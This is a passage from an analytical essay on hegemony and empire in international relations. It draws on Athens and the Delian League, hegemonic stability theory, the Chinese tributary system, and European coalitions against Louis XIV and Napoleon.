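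Athens also began to interfere in how its allies governed themselves. An inscription about Erythrae, on the coast of Asia Minor, sets up a council of 120 citizens chosen by lot and gives Athenian officials a role in appointing it. Historians usually date the text to the late 450s, but the date is uncertain. The evidence from Samos is firmer. In 440 Athens intervened in a war between Samos and Miletus, installed a democracy on Samos and took a hundred hostages. Samian exiles overthrew the new government with Persian help, and Athens recovered the island only after a siege of more than eight months.

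If *arche* means rule by force, the Athenian alliance became an empire in about 470, when Athens stopped Naxos from leaving. The Athenians took longer to describe it that way. In Thucydides' account, their envoys at Sparta in 432 still spoke of their *hegemonia*, while admitting that fear, honour and profit had led them to keep it against their allies' wishes. Two years later, in the same history, Pericles told the Athenians that their rule was like a tyranny, which it may have been wrong to take but was dangerous to let go.

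Doyle's test gives a later date. Leaving an alliance is a decision about foreign policy, so by this test the siege of Naxos turned a voluntary hegemony into a coerced one but did not make it an empire. Tribute is harder to classify, because Athens collected it for a common war but the allies had to raise it at home. Athens clearly controlled domestic government at Erythrae in the late 450s, if the date is right, and on Samos in 440, but Chios kept its fleet and its own form of government for almost another thirty years. In Doyle's terms, Athens was an imperial power over Samos and a hegemon over Chios at the same time, and the name "the Athenian Empire" covers both relationships.

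On Watson's scale, the change also came at Erythrae and Samos, but it was a change to dominion. Local governments continued to run most of the allied cities, so the league as a whole never came under direct administration. By Mearsheimer's definition, Athens was never even a hegemon, because Sparta was a great power in the same system throughout and Persia was close by.

World History Encyclopedia draws the common contrast between an imperial Athens, which imposed supervised democracy on its allies, and a hegemonic Sparta, which was merely the strongest of a group. Doyle's book likewise has a chapter titled "Athens and Sparta: Empire and Hegemony". The contrast is fair as a matter of degree, though Sparta also controlled its allies' domestic politics. Thucydides reports that it took no tribute from them but made sure that friendly oligarchies governed them. According to Wilkinson, Sparta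 went on to appoint governors and levy tribute after defeating Athens in 404. Wilkinson concludes that hegemony and empire are easy to tell apart at the extremes but have no clear dividing line.

### Separate bargains

These definitions are all based on how much the stronger state controls, whereas Nexon and Wright (2007), in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, look at how the control is organised. In their account, an empire rules through local intermediaries, such as client kings, governors or friendly politicians, and makes a different bargain with each periphery. One may pay heavy tribute and keep its own laws, while another pays little but accepts a garrison. In the pure form, each periphery has strong ties to the centre and weak ties to the others, like a wheel with spokes but no rim.

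Independent states usually resist a dominant power by combining against it. The peripheries of an empire find that hard to do, because they have few dealings with each other and their grievances differ. Nexon and Wright argue that in empires, divide and rule therefore replaces the balance of power. But the centre must justify its different bargains to different audiences, and a concession to one periphery may encourage another to demand the same.

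Members of the Delian League at first had ties to one another as well as to Athens, meeting on Delos and making decisions together. Historians do not know exactly when the council stopped meeting, but it left no clear trace after the treasury moved, and from then on each city dealt with Athens more or less separately. Naxos and Thasos had already fought Athens alone, and Samos got very little help from other members. Athens could defeat any single ally, but for a long time the allies never tested whether it could beat most of them at once. After Athens lost a great fleet and army in Sicily in 413, Chios rebelled and other cities followed, and this time Sparta provided ships and Persia provided money.

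Here the network account explains the control that Doyle's test only identifies. A dominant state's power over its subjects can depend as much on their isolation from each other as on its own resources. The account's weakness is that it needs evidence about ties among the subjects, and that evidence is gone for most of the Delian cities. Many ordinary alliances also consist of separate treaties with one strong leader, but Nexon and Wright don't count these as empires because their definition also requires rule through intermediaries.

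They conclude that the United States was, overall, less of an imperial power in 2007 than during the Cold War. If they are right, it became less imperial in the same years that it became the only pole.

McConaughey, Musgrave and Nexon (2018), in *Beyond anarchy*, develop the idea and criticise Lake for reducing hierarchy to a single scale of control. They also ask how much the bargains differ, how freely the centre can act, and whether the centre gets its authority from the members or the members get theirs from the centre. The last question suits Athens well, because the allies put Athens in command in 477 BC, but a generation later Athens was putting allied governments in office.

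*War, interaction capacity, and the structures of state systems* uses another scheme, based on whether the weaker community keeps its legal sovereignty abroad and whether it hands over resources itself or the stronger one extracts them directly. By that standard, Thasos handed over its tribute itself, but the seizure of its mine was direct extraction.

The table sets out what each definition requires, and what someone would have to find in the records to apply it.

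| Definition | Hegemony | Empire | Evidence | Athens as an empire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek historians, in Wilkinson's account | Command that allies accept | Rule by force | Whether members joined freely and could leave | From about 470 BC (Naxos) |
| Doyle | Control of foreign policy | Control of foreign and domestic policy | Who decides on wars and alliances, and who decides on constitutions and laws | From the late 450s (Erythrae) or 440 (Samos), city by city |
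| Watson | Leading state largely determines the others' external relations | Direct administration from the centre | Titles, treaties, and the nationality and powers of officials | Dominion from the same dates, but not direct rule over most members |
| Mearsheimer | Being the only great power in the system | No separate test | Military strength of the other states | Does not apply, and Athens was not a hegemon either |
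| Nexon and Wright | Leadership without rule through intermediaries | Rule through intermediaries and separate bargains | Terms of each bargain, and ties among the subject communities | Probably from the 450s |

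## Hegemony as leadership: public goods, consent and legitimacy

Many economists use "hegemony" in a more benign sense than Doyle or Watson. For them, a hegemon is a state that leads in making and maintaining the basic rules of the international system, which is roughly the definition in *Hegemony, Hierarchy, and Unipolarity*. Such a state might keep its markets open when others close theirs, or lend to foreign governments in a panic. If other states value these services, they have a reason besides fear to go along with it, so its power could go unopposed even if they were able to resist it.

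### Kindleberger's missing stabiliser

The American economist Charles Kindleberger, who had helped prepare the Marshall Plan, set out the argument in *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973). According to Cohen's *A Really Big Question* (2008), Kindleberger thought some country had to keep a fairly open market for imports, continue long-term lending during downturns, and supply short-term money in a crisis. He believed that Britain had done this before 1914 and that no country did it between the wars.

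American lending abroad began to fall in 1928, as investors turned to the booming New York stock market. In 1930 Congress raised tariffs on thousands of imports. When Austria's largest bank failed in May 1931, the Bank of England offered a small loan, but the panic still spread to Germany and then to Britain, which gave up the gold standard in September. By early 1933 world trade had fallen to about a third of its value four years earlier. Kindleberger concluded that Britain had been unable to stabilise the world economy and the United States unwilling, and that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

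Milton Friedman instead blamed the depth of the slump on American monetary policy. According to the Independent Institute, Kindleberger thought this explanation focused too narrowly on one country and one cause. If Friedman was right, better decisions at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, would have prevented much of the damage even without anyone leading the world economy. The two explanations are hard to separate because the Federal Reserve was also the institution best placed to lend abroad.

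Kindleberger drew on Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) to explain why he expected too little stability without a leader. Economists call something a public good if nobody can stop others from enjoying it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Kindleberger thought a stable world economy was a public good. A state that enjoys it without contributing is a free rider, and if enough states try to free ride, nobody contributes.

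The valley from the earlier examples shows how size changes the result. Suppose the river silts up unless somebody dredges it, at a cost of 12 coins a year, and a clear river is worth 40 coins a year to the four states together. If they trade equally, each gains 10. No state will pay 12 to gain 10, so the river silts up, although dredging would have left the valley 28 coins better off. Now suppose Avel has half the trade. A clear river is worth 20 coins to Avel, which pays the whole 12 and is still 8 ahead. Borro, Cass and Dorn share the other 20 coins of benefit and pay nothing. Keohane states the general rule in *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982): actors that are large relative to the group have more reason to provide such goods, and to organise others to provide them.

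Robert Keohane named this idea hegemonic stability theory, though he did not agree with it. In its simplest form, the theory holds that an open and stable economic order needs one dominant state and decays when that state declines. The theory would be wrong if such an order lasted without a dominant state, or broke down while one existed.

By that standard the theory's record is mixed. Stephen Krasner compared trade openness with the distribution of power in six periods between 1820 and the 1970s, and by his own account the theory explained only half of them. The 1920s are also hard to explain, because the United States already had by far the largest economy but did not lead. American unwillingness accounts for this, but a theory that requires both size and will predicts much less than one that requires only size. A leading state can also lose the will to lead. BasisPoint Insight's *Prepare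 For The Global Euro* (2025) drew on Kindleberger to interpret the upheaval that American tariffs had caused.

### Whether it takes only one

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane objected that Olson's logic does not require the provider to be a single state. If trade in the valley is equal again, Avel and Borro can agree to pay 6 coins each. Each gains 10 and so ends up 4 ahead, even though Cass and Dorn still pay nothing. Thomas Schelling used the term "k-group" for a group like this, which is small enough for each member to make its contribution depend on the others'. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* applies similar reasoning to the great powers, which it argues can act as a "group hegemon" under the right institutions.

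But every state would rather be Cass, which gains 10, than Avel, which gains 4, so all four may wait for some other pair to come forward. Even after a pair forms, either member may cheat.

Keohane proposed institutions as a remedy for cheating. Suppose the river takes a year to silt up, so that Borro can save 6 coins by skipping one payment and still use a clear channel. If Avel finds out and stops dredging, Borro loses 4 coins in every later year, and by the second of those years it has lost more than it saved. Borro therefore has good reason not to cheat, provided that Avel will find out and Borro knows it. A shared inspector and published accounts make both more likely. Once these exist, the members have good reason to keep them even after the state that set them up has weakened, because maintaining an institution is easier than building a new one.

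Keohane's argument explains why cooperation continues better than it explains why cooperation starts. The main postwar economic institutions were founded while the United States was dominant, so they are not evidence that states of equal power would have built them. His argument would fail if such institutions collapsed once their founder had really declined, even with inspectors and accounts in place.

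Duncan Snidal went further and argued in 1985 that a hegemon's decline could make everyone better off. Suppose a second channel would cost another 12 coins a year and bring the valley another 16. While Avel has half the trade and the others a sixth each, no two states together gain enough to pay for it. If Avel shrinks and Borro grows until each has two-fifths of the trade, the two together gain 12.8 coins, just enough to pay for the channel, and Borro is now too big to ride free. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, accept Snidal's conclusion but consider the argument for it unsound, and offer a different model.

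The 1970s seemed to test whether cooperation could outlast hegemony. According to Cohen, the American share of world output fell from a third in 1950 to less than a quarter 25 years later, and the American share of world trade fell from about 33 per cent to less than 24. In 1971 the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold, which brought down the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates. Yet world trade stayed fairly open, which looked like cooperation after hegemony.

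But the United States was still the hegemon. Most of the downward trends had levelled off by the end of the 1980s, and Keohane later conceded that Susan Strange, who had called America's lost hegemony a myth, was right about the title of his book, *After Hegemony*. Cooperation had survived the hegemon's decline to a more normal size, which is much weaker evidence that cooperation can last without a hegemon than if the hegemon had disappeared. The episode does not support the simple version of hegemonic stability theory either, because the monetary system broke down while the United States still had the world's largest economy.

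### Leader or exploiter

So far Avel has paid for everyone, but it could station soldiers at the locks and charge tolls. Cass, which has a sixth of the trade, would still be better off paying a toll of 3 coins than it was with a silted river. A toll of 8 coins would cost Cass more than the clear river is worth to it, and if Avel can force Cass to pay, the dredging has become a way to extract money from it.

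Robert Gilpin and Krasner both stressed the leader's self-interest. In their versions, a dominant state builds an open order because it suits that state, which may use threats to make others open their markets or share the costs. Eichengreen's *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* (1987) distinguishes a theory in which every participant gains from one in which most or all of the benefit goes to the hegemon. The difference matters for consent, because followers in the second kind of order would be glad to see it end.

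Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, reviews three assumptions that critics had attacked. The critics doubted that a hegemon would want free trade, because a very large buyer can gain from a tariff when foreign sellers cut their prices to keep selling to it. They doubted that open trade is a public good, because a state can close its market to one country and leave it open to the rest. They also doubted that only a hegemon could supply open trade. On tariffs, Gowa replied that a hegemon that considers the future might forgo them to protect its reputation.

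Threats are also difficult to use because carrying them out can hurt the country that made them, as Eichengreen shows with a simple game. Two countries have fixed exchange rates. Either can devalue, which makes its exports cheaper and wins it, say, 2 points of output from the other. But each devaluation also disrupts the monetary system, which reduces the two countries' combined output by 10 points, split in proportion to their size. If they are equal, a country that devalues loses 5 points to gain 2, so neither does. If one is nine times as large as the other, the small country loses 1 point to gain 2, so it devalues. The large one could win back its 2 points by devaluing too, but it would lose another 9, so it doesn't retaliate.

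In this game the hegemon has strong reasons to obey the rules and almost none to punish a small state that breaks them. This result depends on the assumption that the hegemon's only weapon is the exchange rate, which is a clumsy one. A hegemon could instead refuse a loan, with little harm to itself, or use military force, as Athens did when Naxos tried to leave the Delian League. Still, Eichengreen's history lends the result some support. He finds that negotiation and collaboration among governments were central to the monetary system even in the years of British and American dominance.

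### Two accounts of consent

Governments sometimes kept to the gold standard even when it was doing them serious harm. France stayed on it until 1936, five years after Britain had left, and had a longer slump as a result. Neither public goods nor threats explain this well. Eichengreen, quoted in E-International Relations, called the "mentality" of the gold standard a "hegemonic ideology" among the central bankers and politicians who ran economic policy.

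The Canadian scholar Robert Cox based his theory of world order on this sort of hegemony. He took the idea from Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist who wrote in Mussolini's prisons and wanted to know why workers in western Europe had not revolted as Russian workers had. Gramsci argued that the ruling classes there governed by consent as well as force, because schools, churches and newspapers made an order that served the rulers look like common sense.

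In *Gramsci, Hegemony and International Relations* (1983), Cox extended Gramsci's concept of hegemony to relations between states. The leading class of a dominant state spreads its way of organising the economy abroad, and elites in other countries adopt it. International organisations then write its principles into rules, make some concessions to weaker states, and recruit talented people from them. Force stays in the background. A finance minister who cuts tariffs because economics textbooks recommend it, for example, does not have to be bribed or threatened. Cox thought world order had been hegemonic in this sense only from about 1845 to 1875 and from 1945 to 1965, so in his view a state could be dominant without being a hegemon.

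Cox's account would be wrong about a particular order if foreign elites complied only while somebody was paying or watching them, or if they widely preferred some other order and said so among themselves. This is hard to check from outside, because an official who believes in the system and one who merely sees no alternative will behave alike until an alternative appears. The best evidence therefore comes from moments when officials suddenly have little to lose by disobeying.

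John Ikenberry treats consent more as a bargain, and *After Victory* (2001) examines that bargain in the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. The winner of a great war knows that its lead will shrink, while weaker states fear that it will either dominate or abandon them. The winner can reassure them by accepting rules and joining institutions that give them a voice and make it harder for the winner to act alone. In return, they commit themselves to an order that the winner designed. The winner gives up some immediate gains for an order that may outlast the peak of its power.

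Realists object that a state strong enough to make the rules is also strong enough to break them. Ikenberry answers that if it does, other states will cooperate less afterwards. His account would fail if the leader ignored the rules whenever they became inconvenient and lost no cooperation as a result, or if it kept the rules and other states armed against it anyway. The first of these partly happened in 1971, when the United States ended gold convertibility, a central commitment, without consulting its allies. But the allies stayed in its alliances and its other institutions, which is roughly what Ikenberry would expect if they valued the order for more than one of its rules.

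### China and its tributaries

Between about 1300 and 1900, East Asian rulers openly ranked themselves below the emperor of China, which makes the region a natural place to look for consent. The Ming dynasty ruled China from 1368 to 1644, and the Qing, founded by Manchus from the north-east, ruled until 1912. A new king in Korea or Vietnam asked the emperor for investiture, a formal recognition as his country's rightful ruler, and sent embassies with local products as tribute. *On The Ch'ing Tributary System* (Fairbank and Têng, 1941) describes the full ceremony before the emperor, in which envoys knelt three times and prostrated themselves nine times. Rulers who submitted got recognition and lucrative trade, according to *Hegemon and Instability* (2022).

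The political scientist David Kang makes the best-known case that this hierarchy was stable because its members accepted it. *The Puzzle*, the opening chapter of his 2010 book on the region, contrasts Europe, where formally equal states fought incessantly, with East Asia, where formally unequal states had a long peace. Kang, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy*, test the idea on Vietnam, using a court history that Vietnamese scholars compiled in the nineteenth century. Vietnam sent 74 tribute missions to the Ming, and 42 to the Qing between 1644 and 1839. A mission could involve hundreds of people and a six-month stay in Beijing.

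The history records 279 violent incidents from 1365 to 1789. Of these, 189 were internal revolts or struggles over who should rule, and 87 involved outsiders. Kang and colleagues found little sign that Vietnam fortified itself against China. Vietnam also did not ally with Champa, its southern neighbour, against China. Both took their quarrels with each other to the Chinese court.

These findings are useful, but some of the figures make the argument look stronger than it is. The article gives 27 years of interstate war in one place and 39 in another. It also says that China features in only 8.4 per cent of entries, but that figure is China's share of all participants. Each incident has about two participants, so China took part in up to 47 incidents, or one in six, and these could make up half of all clashes with outsiders. Most of the war entries come from the Ming occupation of 1407 to 1427,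 which Kang and colleagues regard as an anomaly.

The first Ming emperor put Vietnam on a list of countries that his descendants were not to invade. The rule lasted less than ten years after his death. A minister named Hồ Quý Ly had overthrown the Trần dynasty, and a member of the fallen family appealed to the Ming for help. The Ming sent him home with an escort, which Vietnamese troops ambushed and destroyed. The reigning emperor responded with an army of 215,000, which conquered the country and stayed for twenty years. Kang and colleagues stress that the original request came from the Vietnamese side. Although this helps explain why the army came, it doesn't explain the long occupation.

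The best evidence for consent is probably that two Vietnamese rulers sought a lower rank just after defeating Chinese armies. In 1427 Lê Lợi defeated a Ming army of 100,000 and immediately offered to become a vassal and pay tribute. Nguyễn Huệ did the same after driving out a Qing expedition in 1789.

A ruler who defers to a stronger state may still be afraid of the next war. Hui, in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*, argues that peace came from repeated lessons in the futility of fighting. Campaigns in Vietnam or Korea could empty the Chinese treasury and drive peasants to revolt, so each dynasty learned to settle for polite language about family ties. The dates somewhat support Hui. Kang and colleagues write of eight centuries of stable hierarchy, but their data begin in 1365 and so leave out three Mongol invasions of Vietnam from China in the thirteenth century.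 The threat of force also persisted after 1427. In 1540, with a Ming army of 100,000 on the border, the Vietnamese ruler Mạc Đăng Dung and forty officials crawled across it bareheaded to submit.

Korea's history shows that tribute ceremonies are poor evidence of consent. The Korean court seems to have respected the Ming sincerely, especially after Ming armies helped it against a Japanese invasion in the 1590s. The Manchus then invaded Korea twice, and in 1637 they made its king prostrate himself before their emperor and hand over his sons as hostages. Korea sent tribute to the Qing for the next two and a half centuries and never fought them again. But in 1704 the court built an altar to the dead Ming emperors, and many scholars went on dating their writings by the last Ming reign. The Koreans despised the Qing, yet performed much the same rituals for them as they had for the Ming. In Cox's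 terms, they believed in the order but did not think the Qing should lead it.

Vietnamese rulers made a similar distinction. According to *Tribute System*, kings of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries professed loyalty to the ideal of a wise Chinese suzerain while regarding the actual Qing court as decadent. They also called themselves emperors at home. Baldanza's *Ming China and Vietnam* begins with the founder of the Nguyễn dynasty, who asked the Qing court for recognition in 1802. He wanted to call his country Nam Việt, the name of an ancient kingdom that had included part of southern China. The Qing reversed the words, and he accepted "Việt Nam". Qing recognition was useful to him because his claim to the throne was new. This fits the argument in Lee's *China's Hegemony* (2016) that neighbouring rulers accepted, defied or challenged China according to what would make them legitimate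 among their own people.

Japan accepted, challenged and ignored China's primacy at different times. In the early 1400s the shogun Ashikaga Yoshimitsu accepted the title of king from Ming China and received licensed trade in return. In the 1590s Toyotomi Hideyoshi invaded Korea, hoping to go on to conquer China, and refused to settle for the title of king. The later Tokugawa shoguns sent no tribute, and China took no action against them.

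China seldom tried to direct what its tributaries did, even in foreign affairs. When Vietnam destroyed Champa's capital in 1471, the Ming court protested but sent no army, although Champa was its tributary too. This was weak hegemony by Doyle's test, and China fell well short of Kindleberger's stabiliser as a provider of security. China's neighbours clearly accepted its rank, but it usually asked for little more, so the record offers much less evidence about whether they would have accepted its control.

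The peace also did not extend to all of China's neighbors. The Qing sent four expeditions into Burma in the 1760s and fought for decades against the Zunghars, a Mongol people whose state they destroyed in the 1750s. Kang's *East Asian International Relations Peaceful and Stable for Centuries* allows for this by separating the stable relations among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan from endemic conflict on the northern and western frontier. But Korea, Vietnam and Japan were also the neighbors that shared most of China's written culture. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether the shared culture kept the peace or whether settled kingdoms with clear borders were easier to live beside than mobile rivals on the steppe.

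Some tributaries may have cared about little except trade. Fairbank and Têng call it a commonplace that tribute was "a cloak for trade". Merchants reached China in AD 166 claiming to be envoys of Marcus Aurelius, and in 1502 a provincial governor reported more than 150 self-styled rulers trading from the west. The emperor's gifts in return were usually worth more than the tribute, but Fairbank and Têng think it too simple to say that China was buying its own supremacy. The arrangement could last because the court got the submission it valued and the visitors got the goods they wanted.

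Trade explains fairly well why Ryukyu, a small island kingdom between Japan and China, kept paying tribute to China, though trade alone would not explain the Korean altar. The Japanese domain of Satsuma conquered Ryukyu in 1609 and had it continue the tribute missions because they brought in Chinese goods. Chinese envoys continued to invest Ryukyu's kings for more than two centuries, and Satsuma's officials moved out of sight whenever the envoys came.

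## Balancing against a dominant power: Europe and the oceans since 1495

China's neighbours mostly tolerated its primacy, but European states have repeatedly gone to war to stop one of them from dominating the rest. In February 1495 Charles VIII of France took Naples after marching through Italy with little resistance. Within six weeks Venice, the Pope, Spain and the Holy Roman Emperor had formed a league against him with Milan, which had earlier encouraged him to come. By the end of the year he was back in France.

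Balance-of-power theory treats such episodes as examples of a general rule that when one state becomes too strong, others combine to check it. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994) quotes Waltz's version, in which "success leads to failure" because too much power in one place provokes opposition. If the rule always held, a state could remain unmatched for a long time, but others would resist it before long.

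### Four premises

The theory is easier to test when its premises are separated:

1. States value their independence more than anything a dominant state could offer them.
2. They recognise the strongest state as the main threat.
3. They act against it together, and before it is too late.
4. Their joint strength is enough to stop it.

If all four premises hold, no state comes to dominate the system, but one may if any premise fails. Assyria, Qin and Rome overcame most of their rivals, so at least one premise must have failed in each of those systems.

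*Grand strategy* (McCallion 2024) distinguishes between internal and external balancing. In internal balancing, a state builds up its own strength, for example with a larger army or better weapons. In external balancing, it finds allies. (Resistance by milder means, known as soft balancing, matters mainly for the United States after 1991.) A state that does neither may bandwagon, or join the stronger side, out of fear or, as Schweller stresses, for a share of the gains. It may also pass the buck by leaving others to oppose the threat. The Soviet Union did this in 1939 when it signed a pact with Germany and left Britain and France to fight. The policy seemed to work until Germany defeated France and then invaded the Soviet Union.

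Theorists have revised the second premise most. Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) argues that states respond to threats, and that how threatening a state is depends on its distance, ability to attack and apparent intentions as well as its strength. This explains why a small country may worry more about a medium-sized neighbour than about a far more powerful state on another continent. The revision also makes the theory harder to refute, because historians who know that a coalition formed can usually find evidence of alarming intentions.

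### Why sixty can lose to forty

Suppose a leading state has 40 units of strength and faces five others with 12 each. Together the five have 60 and can stop it. If two stay out, the other three have only 36 and the leader prevails. If one joins the leader instead, the leader prevails by 52 to 48. The coalition falls short by 4 in both cases, because a state that changes sides takes 12 units from the coalition and gives them to the leader.

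War is expensive, and any four of the states together have 48 units, which is enough to win. Each state can therefore reason that the others will manage without it. One state can safely stay out, but if two do, the coalition loses. The leader can weaken the coalition further by offering one state part of its neighbour's territory.

If the leader is stronger, with 50 units, four states are no longer enough, so no state can count on the others to win without its help. Each state then has a better reason to join, but the coalition fails if even one stays away.

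Delay in forming a coalition is also dangerous. Suppose the leader starts with 40 units of strength and five other states have 12 each. The leader attacks them one at a time and keeps half the strength of each state it conquers. After one conquest it has 46 units and the remaining four states have 48 between them. After two it has 52 and the remaining three have 36, so even a coalition of all three would be weaker than the leader.

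The example favors the coalition by assuming that allied armies' strengths simply add up. In practice, allies quarrel over where to fight, arrive late, and keep their best troops at home. If this wastes a third of the coalition's strength, its 60 units are worth 40 and it has no advantage left.

### The coalitions against Louis XIV

Louis XIV took personal control of the French government in 1661. France had about 20 million people, roughly four times as many as England and Wales, and by the 1690s it had an army of more than 300,000 men.

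When Louis XIV attacked the Dutch Republic in 1672, England, Cologne and Münster joined him. Spain, the Emperor and Brandenburg came to the Republic's aid only after French troops had overrun much of it. England made peace in 1674. The Republic survived, partly because the Dutch had flooded their own land to stop the French advance.

The next coalition was much larger. France invaded the Rhineland in 1688, and a few months later William of Orange, the Dutch leader, became king of England as William III. By 1690 England, the Dutch, Spain, the Emperor, Savoy, Brandenburg and Bavaria were all at war with Louis. Savoy changed sides in 1696 in return for a fortress that Louis held, and the war ended in something like a draw in 1697.

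The last and longest of these wars began over who should inherit the Spanish empire. William first tried to settle the question with Louis through treaties that divided the inheritance between the claimants. But in 1700 the king of Spain died and left everything to Louis's grandson Philip. England and the Dutch recognised Philip as king, but changed their minds after Louis sent troops into the Spanish Netherlands and obtained trading privileges in Spain's colonies. In September 1701 they allied with the Emperor. Prussia, Portugal and Savoy joined them later, Savoy having begun the war on the French side. Bavaria, which had fought against Louis in the previous war, now fought for him.

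The allies won most of the great battles, but their own candidate for the Spanish throne inherited Austria in 1711 and became Emperor. If he had also gained Spain, he might have become as dangerous as Louis. Britain stopped fighting in 1712, and the peace of Utrecht the next year let Philip keep Spain if he gave up his claim to France. The British still cared about the balance of power, but they no longer saw France as the only threat to it.

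### Who fought Napoleon, and who joined him

France fought a series of coalitions between 1792 and 1815. Napoleon took power in 1799, during the war against the second. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, argues that the whole period was one long contest, because revolutionary France had already claimed much of the territory that Napoleon later fought to keep. Britain was at war with France for nearly all of this period, while the other powers joined and left the coalitions.

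| State | On France's side | How this came about |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1796–1808 | Made peace after a French invasion, then an alliance the next year |
| Bavaria | 1805–1813 | Signed an alliance in August 1805, when war with Austria was near |
| Saxony | 1806–1813 | Changed sides after France defeated it and Prussia at Jena |
| Russia | 1807–1810 | Made an alliance at Tilsit after its defeat at Friedland, and broke with French trade policy at the end of 1810 |
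| Denmark | 1807–1814 | Joined France after Britain bombarded Copenhagen and took the Danish fleet |
| Prussia | 1812 | Supplied troops for the invasion of Russia, with French garrisons on its soil |
| Austria | 1812 | Supplied troops for the same invasion, after losing four wars to France |

Rosecrance and Lo (1996), in *Balancing, Stability, and War*, judge Napoleon's threat to the international system at least as great as the Soviet one, yet conclude that states balanced against the Soviet Union but not against Napoleon. Whiteneck replies that most of the continental states fought first and gave in only after crushing defeats or invasion. In Whiteneck's view, Spain had no real choice in the 1790s because the French offer amounted to "join or die".

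This is a fair answer for Russia and Austria, but it works less well for Prussia, which made peace with France in 1795 and stayed neutral for eleven years while Austria lost three wars. In 1803 Prussia received several times as much territory as it had lost to France on the Rhine, and it accepted Hanover from Napoleon after Austria's defeat at Austerlitz in December 1805. It went to war with France in October 1806, when Austria could no longer help, and lost most of its army within weeks. Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg had all come to terms with Napoleon before Austerlitz, although Whiteneck writes that the battle allowed him to draw them in. Bavaria's ruler was afraid of Austria, which invaded his country in September 1805. He also gained from siding with Napoleon, and by January 1806 he was a king and had acquired the Tyrol.

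Whiteneck explains the states' behaviour with a simple game between France and a continental power such as Austria. Austria can join a coalition or stay out, while France can threaten Austria or offer it rewards. Each side ranks the four outcomes from 1, the worst, to 4, the best. France prefers making threats whatever Austria does. If Austria faces threats without active British help, it ranks staying out at 2 and joining at 1, so it stays out. With British money, ships and troops, it ranks staying out at 1 and joining at 4, so it joins.

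In Whiteneck's payoffs, Austria's best choice once Britain is active depends on what France does, although Whiteneck calls joining the coalition Austria's dominant strategy. If France offers rewards, Austria gets 3 by staying out and only 2 by joining. If France could have committed itself to offering rewards, it would have kept Austria out and received 3, instead of the 2 it gets when its threats drive Austria into the coalition. But once Austria was out, France would do better still by returning to threats, so Austria would have had to trust Napoleon. It had little reason to, because his treaties with Austria in 1805 and 1809 had each taken large provinces from it.

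The game also assumes that a British-backed coalition is worth joining, which was not always true. Austria fought with British subsidies in 1805 and 1809 and lost both times. In 1809 Prussia stayed out and Russia was formally on the French side. Whiteneck stresses that the coalitions usually had more total resources than France. The coalitions struggled to use these resources because French armies could move quickly between fronts under one command, while Britain could not land a force large enough to face a main French army alone.

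In 1812 Napoleon invaded Russia with about 600,000 men, roughly half of them from allied or subject countries, and lost most of them. Prussia joined Russia in the spring of 1813, and Austria followed in August. Bavaria changed sides in October, the week before the battle of Leipzig, where the allies had more than 300,000 men against Napoleon's roughly 200,000. Separate peaces had ruined the earlier coalitions, so in March 1814 Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia each promised not to make one and to keep 150,000 men in the field. Britain also agreed to pay the others £5 million a year.

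A coalition stopped Napoleon, but only after more than twenty years of war with France, and his decision to march on Moscow helped a good deal. From 1807 to 1812, Austria was the only great power on the continent to fight him, and it lost. Anyone living in those years could reasonably have thought that the theory of balancing was wrong.

### Schroeder's objection

The historian Paul Schroeder thought the theory was wrong about much more than those five years. In *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994), he surveyed about three centuries of European politics and argued that threatened states often did something other than balance. Many hid, by declaring neutrality or withdrawing from a dispute and hoping the danger would pass. Others bandwagoned, joining the stronger side, and some tried to rise above the conflict through law or new institutions. In 1785, for example, when Austria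 and Prussia were both threatening the smaller German states, some of these states appealed to the law of the Holy Roman Empire and tried to form their own union.

Schroeder also questioned the motives of states that did fight. *History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder, 1995) discusses several of these cases. The Dutch once negotiated with France for a share of the Spanish Netherlands when they might have opposed it. Austria was often more interested in expanding south-east at the Ottomans' expense than in containing France. William III's treaties with Louis XIV would have increased French power while serving British trade, and England entered the war of 1701 partly for colonial and commercial gains.

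Colin and Miriam Elman, two of the writers in that exchange, accept that Schroeder's evidence counts against Waltz's prediction and call this an important finding, but they deny that it refutes all of realism. A weak state that hides is still responding to danger in a way that suits its size, and a state that bandwagons for territory is still pursuing power. Some realists, such as Robert Gilpin, expect long periods of hegemony because challenging the leader usually looks hopeless.

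The Elmans are right that such behaviour can be rational and self-interested. But a theory that allows states to balance, hide or bandwagon is of very little use in predicting whether a dominant power will meet resistance, so in defending it this way they give up the prediction that matters most here.

Schroeder's argument also has a weakness, because a count of states gives Baden the same weight as Russia. Small states had good reason to hide, since their armies could seldom change the result. A dozen of them could stay neutral without saving Louis XIV from a coalition of England, Austria and the Dutch. The behavior of the great powers matters most for balance-of-power theory, so Prussia's eleven years of neutrality damage it more than anything the smaller German states did. England's mixed motives in 1701 hardly damage it, because English troops were as much of a problem for Louis whatever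 England's reasons for sending them.

### Five centuries of armies

The Napoleonic Wars provide evidence both for the theory, such as the coalition against France in 1813, and against it, such as Russia's alliance with France in 1807. To test the theory more systematically, Jack Levy and William Thompson studied the whole period in *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe, 1495–1999* (2005). They measured land power by the size of armies, and the leading state's strength by its share of all the great powers' soldiers. They then examined how often other great powers allied against the leader, and whether they did so more often as its share grew.

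The other great powers tended strongly to ally against the strongest power only when it had about a third or more of the total. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, summarise the result as systematic balancing against land powers that approached hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker leaders.

When the leading state has a third of all the soldiers, the others together have twice as many, so on average coalitions became common while they still had a good chance of winning. The finding also fits the earlier example, in which a stronger leader gives each of the others less reason to think it can safely stay out. But the same pattern would appear if states simply found large armies more frightening, and the figures don't show which explanation is right.

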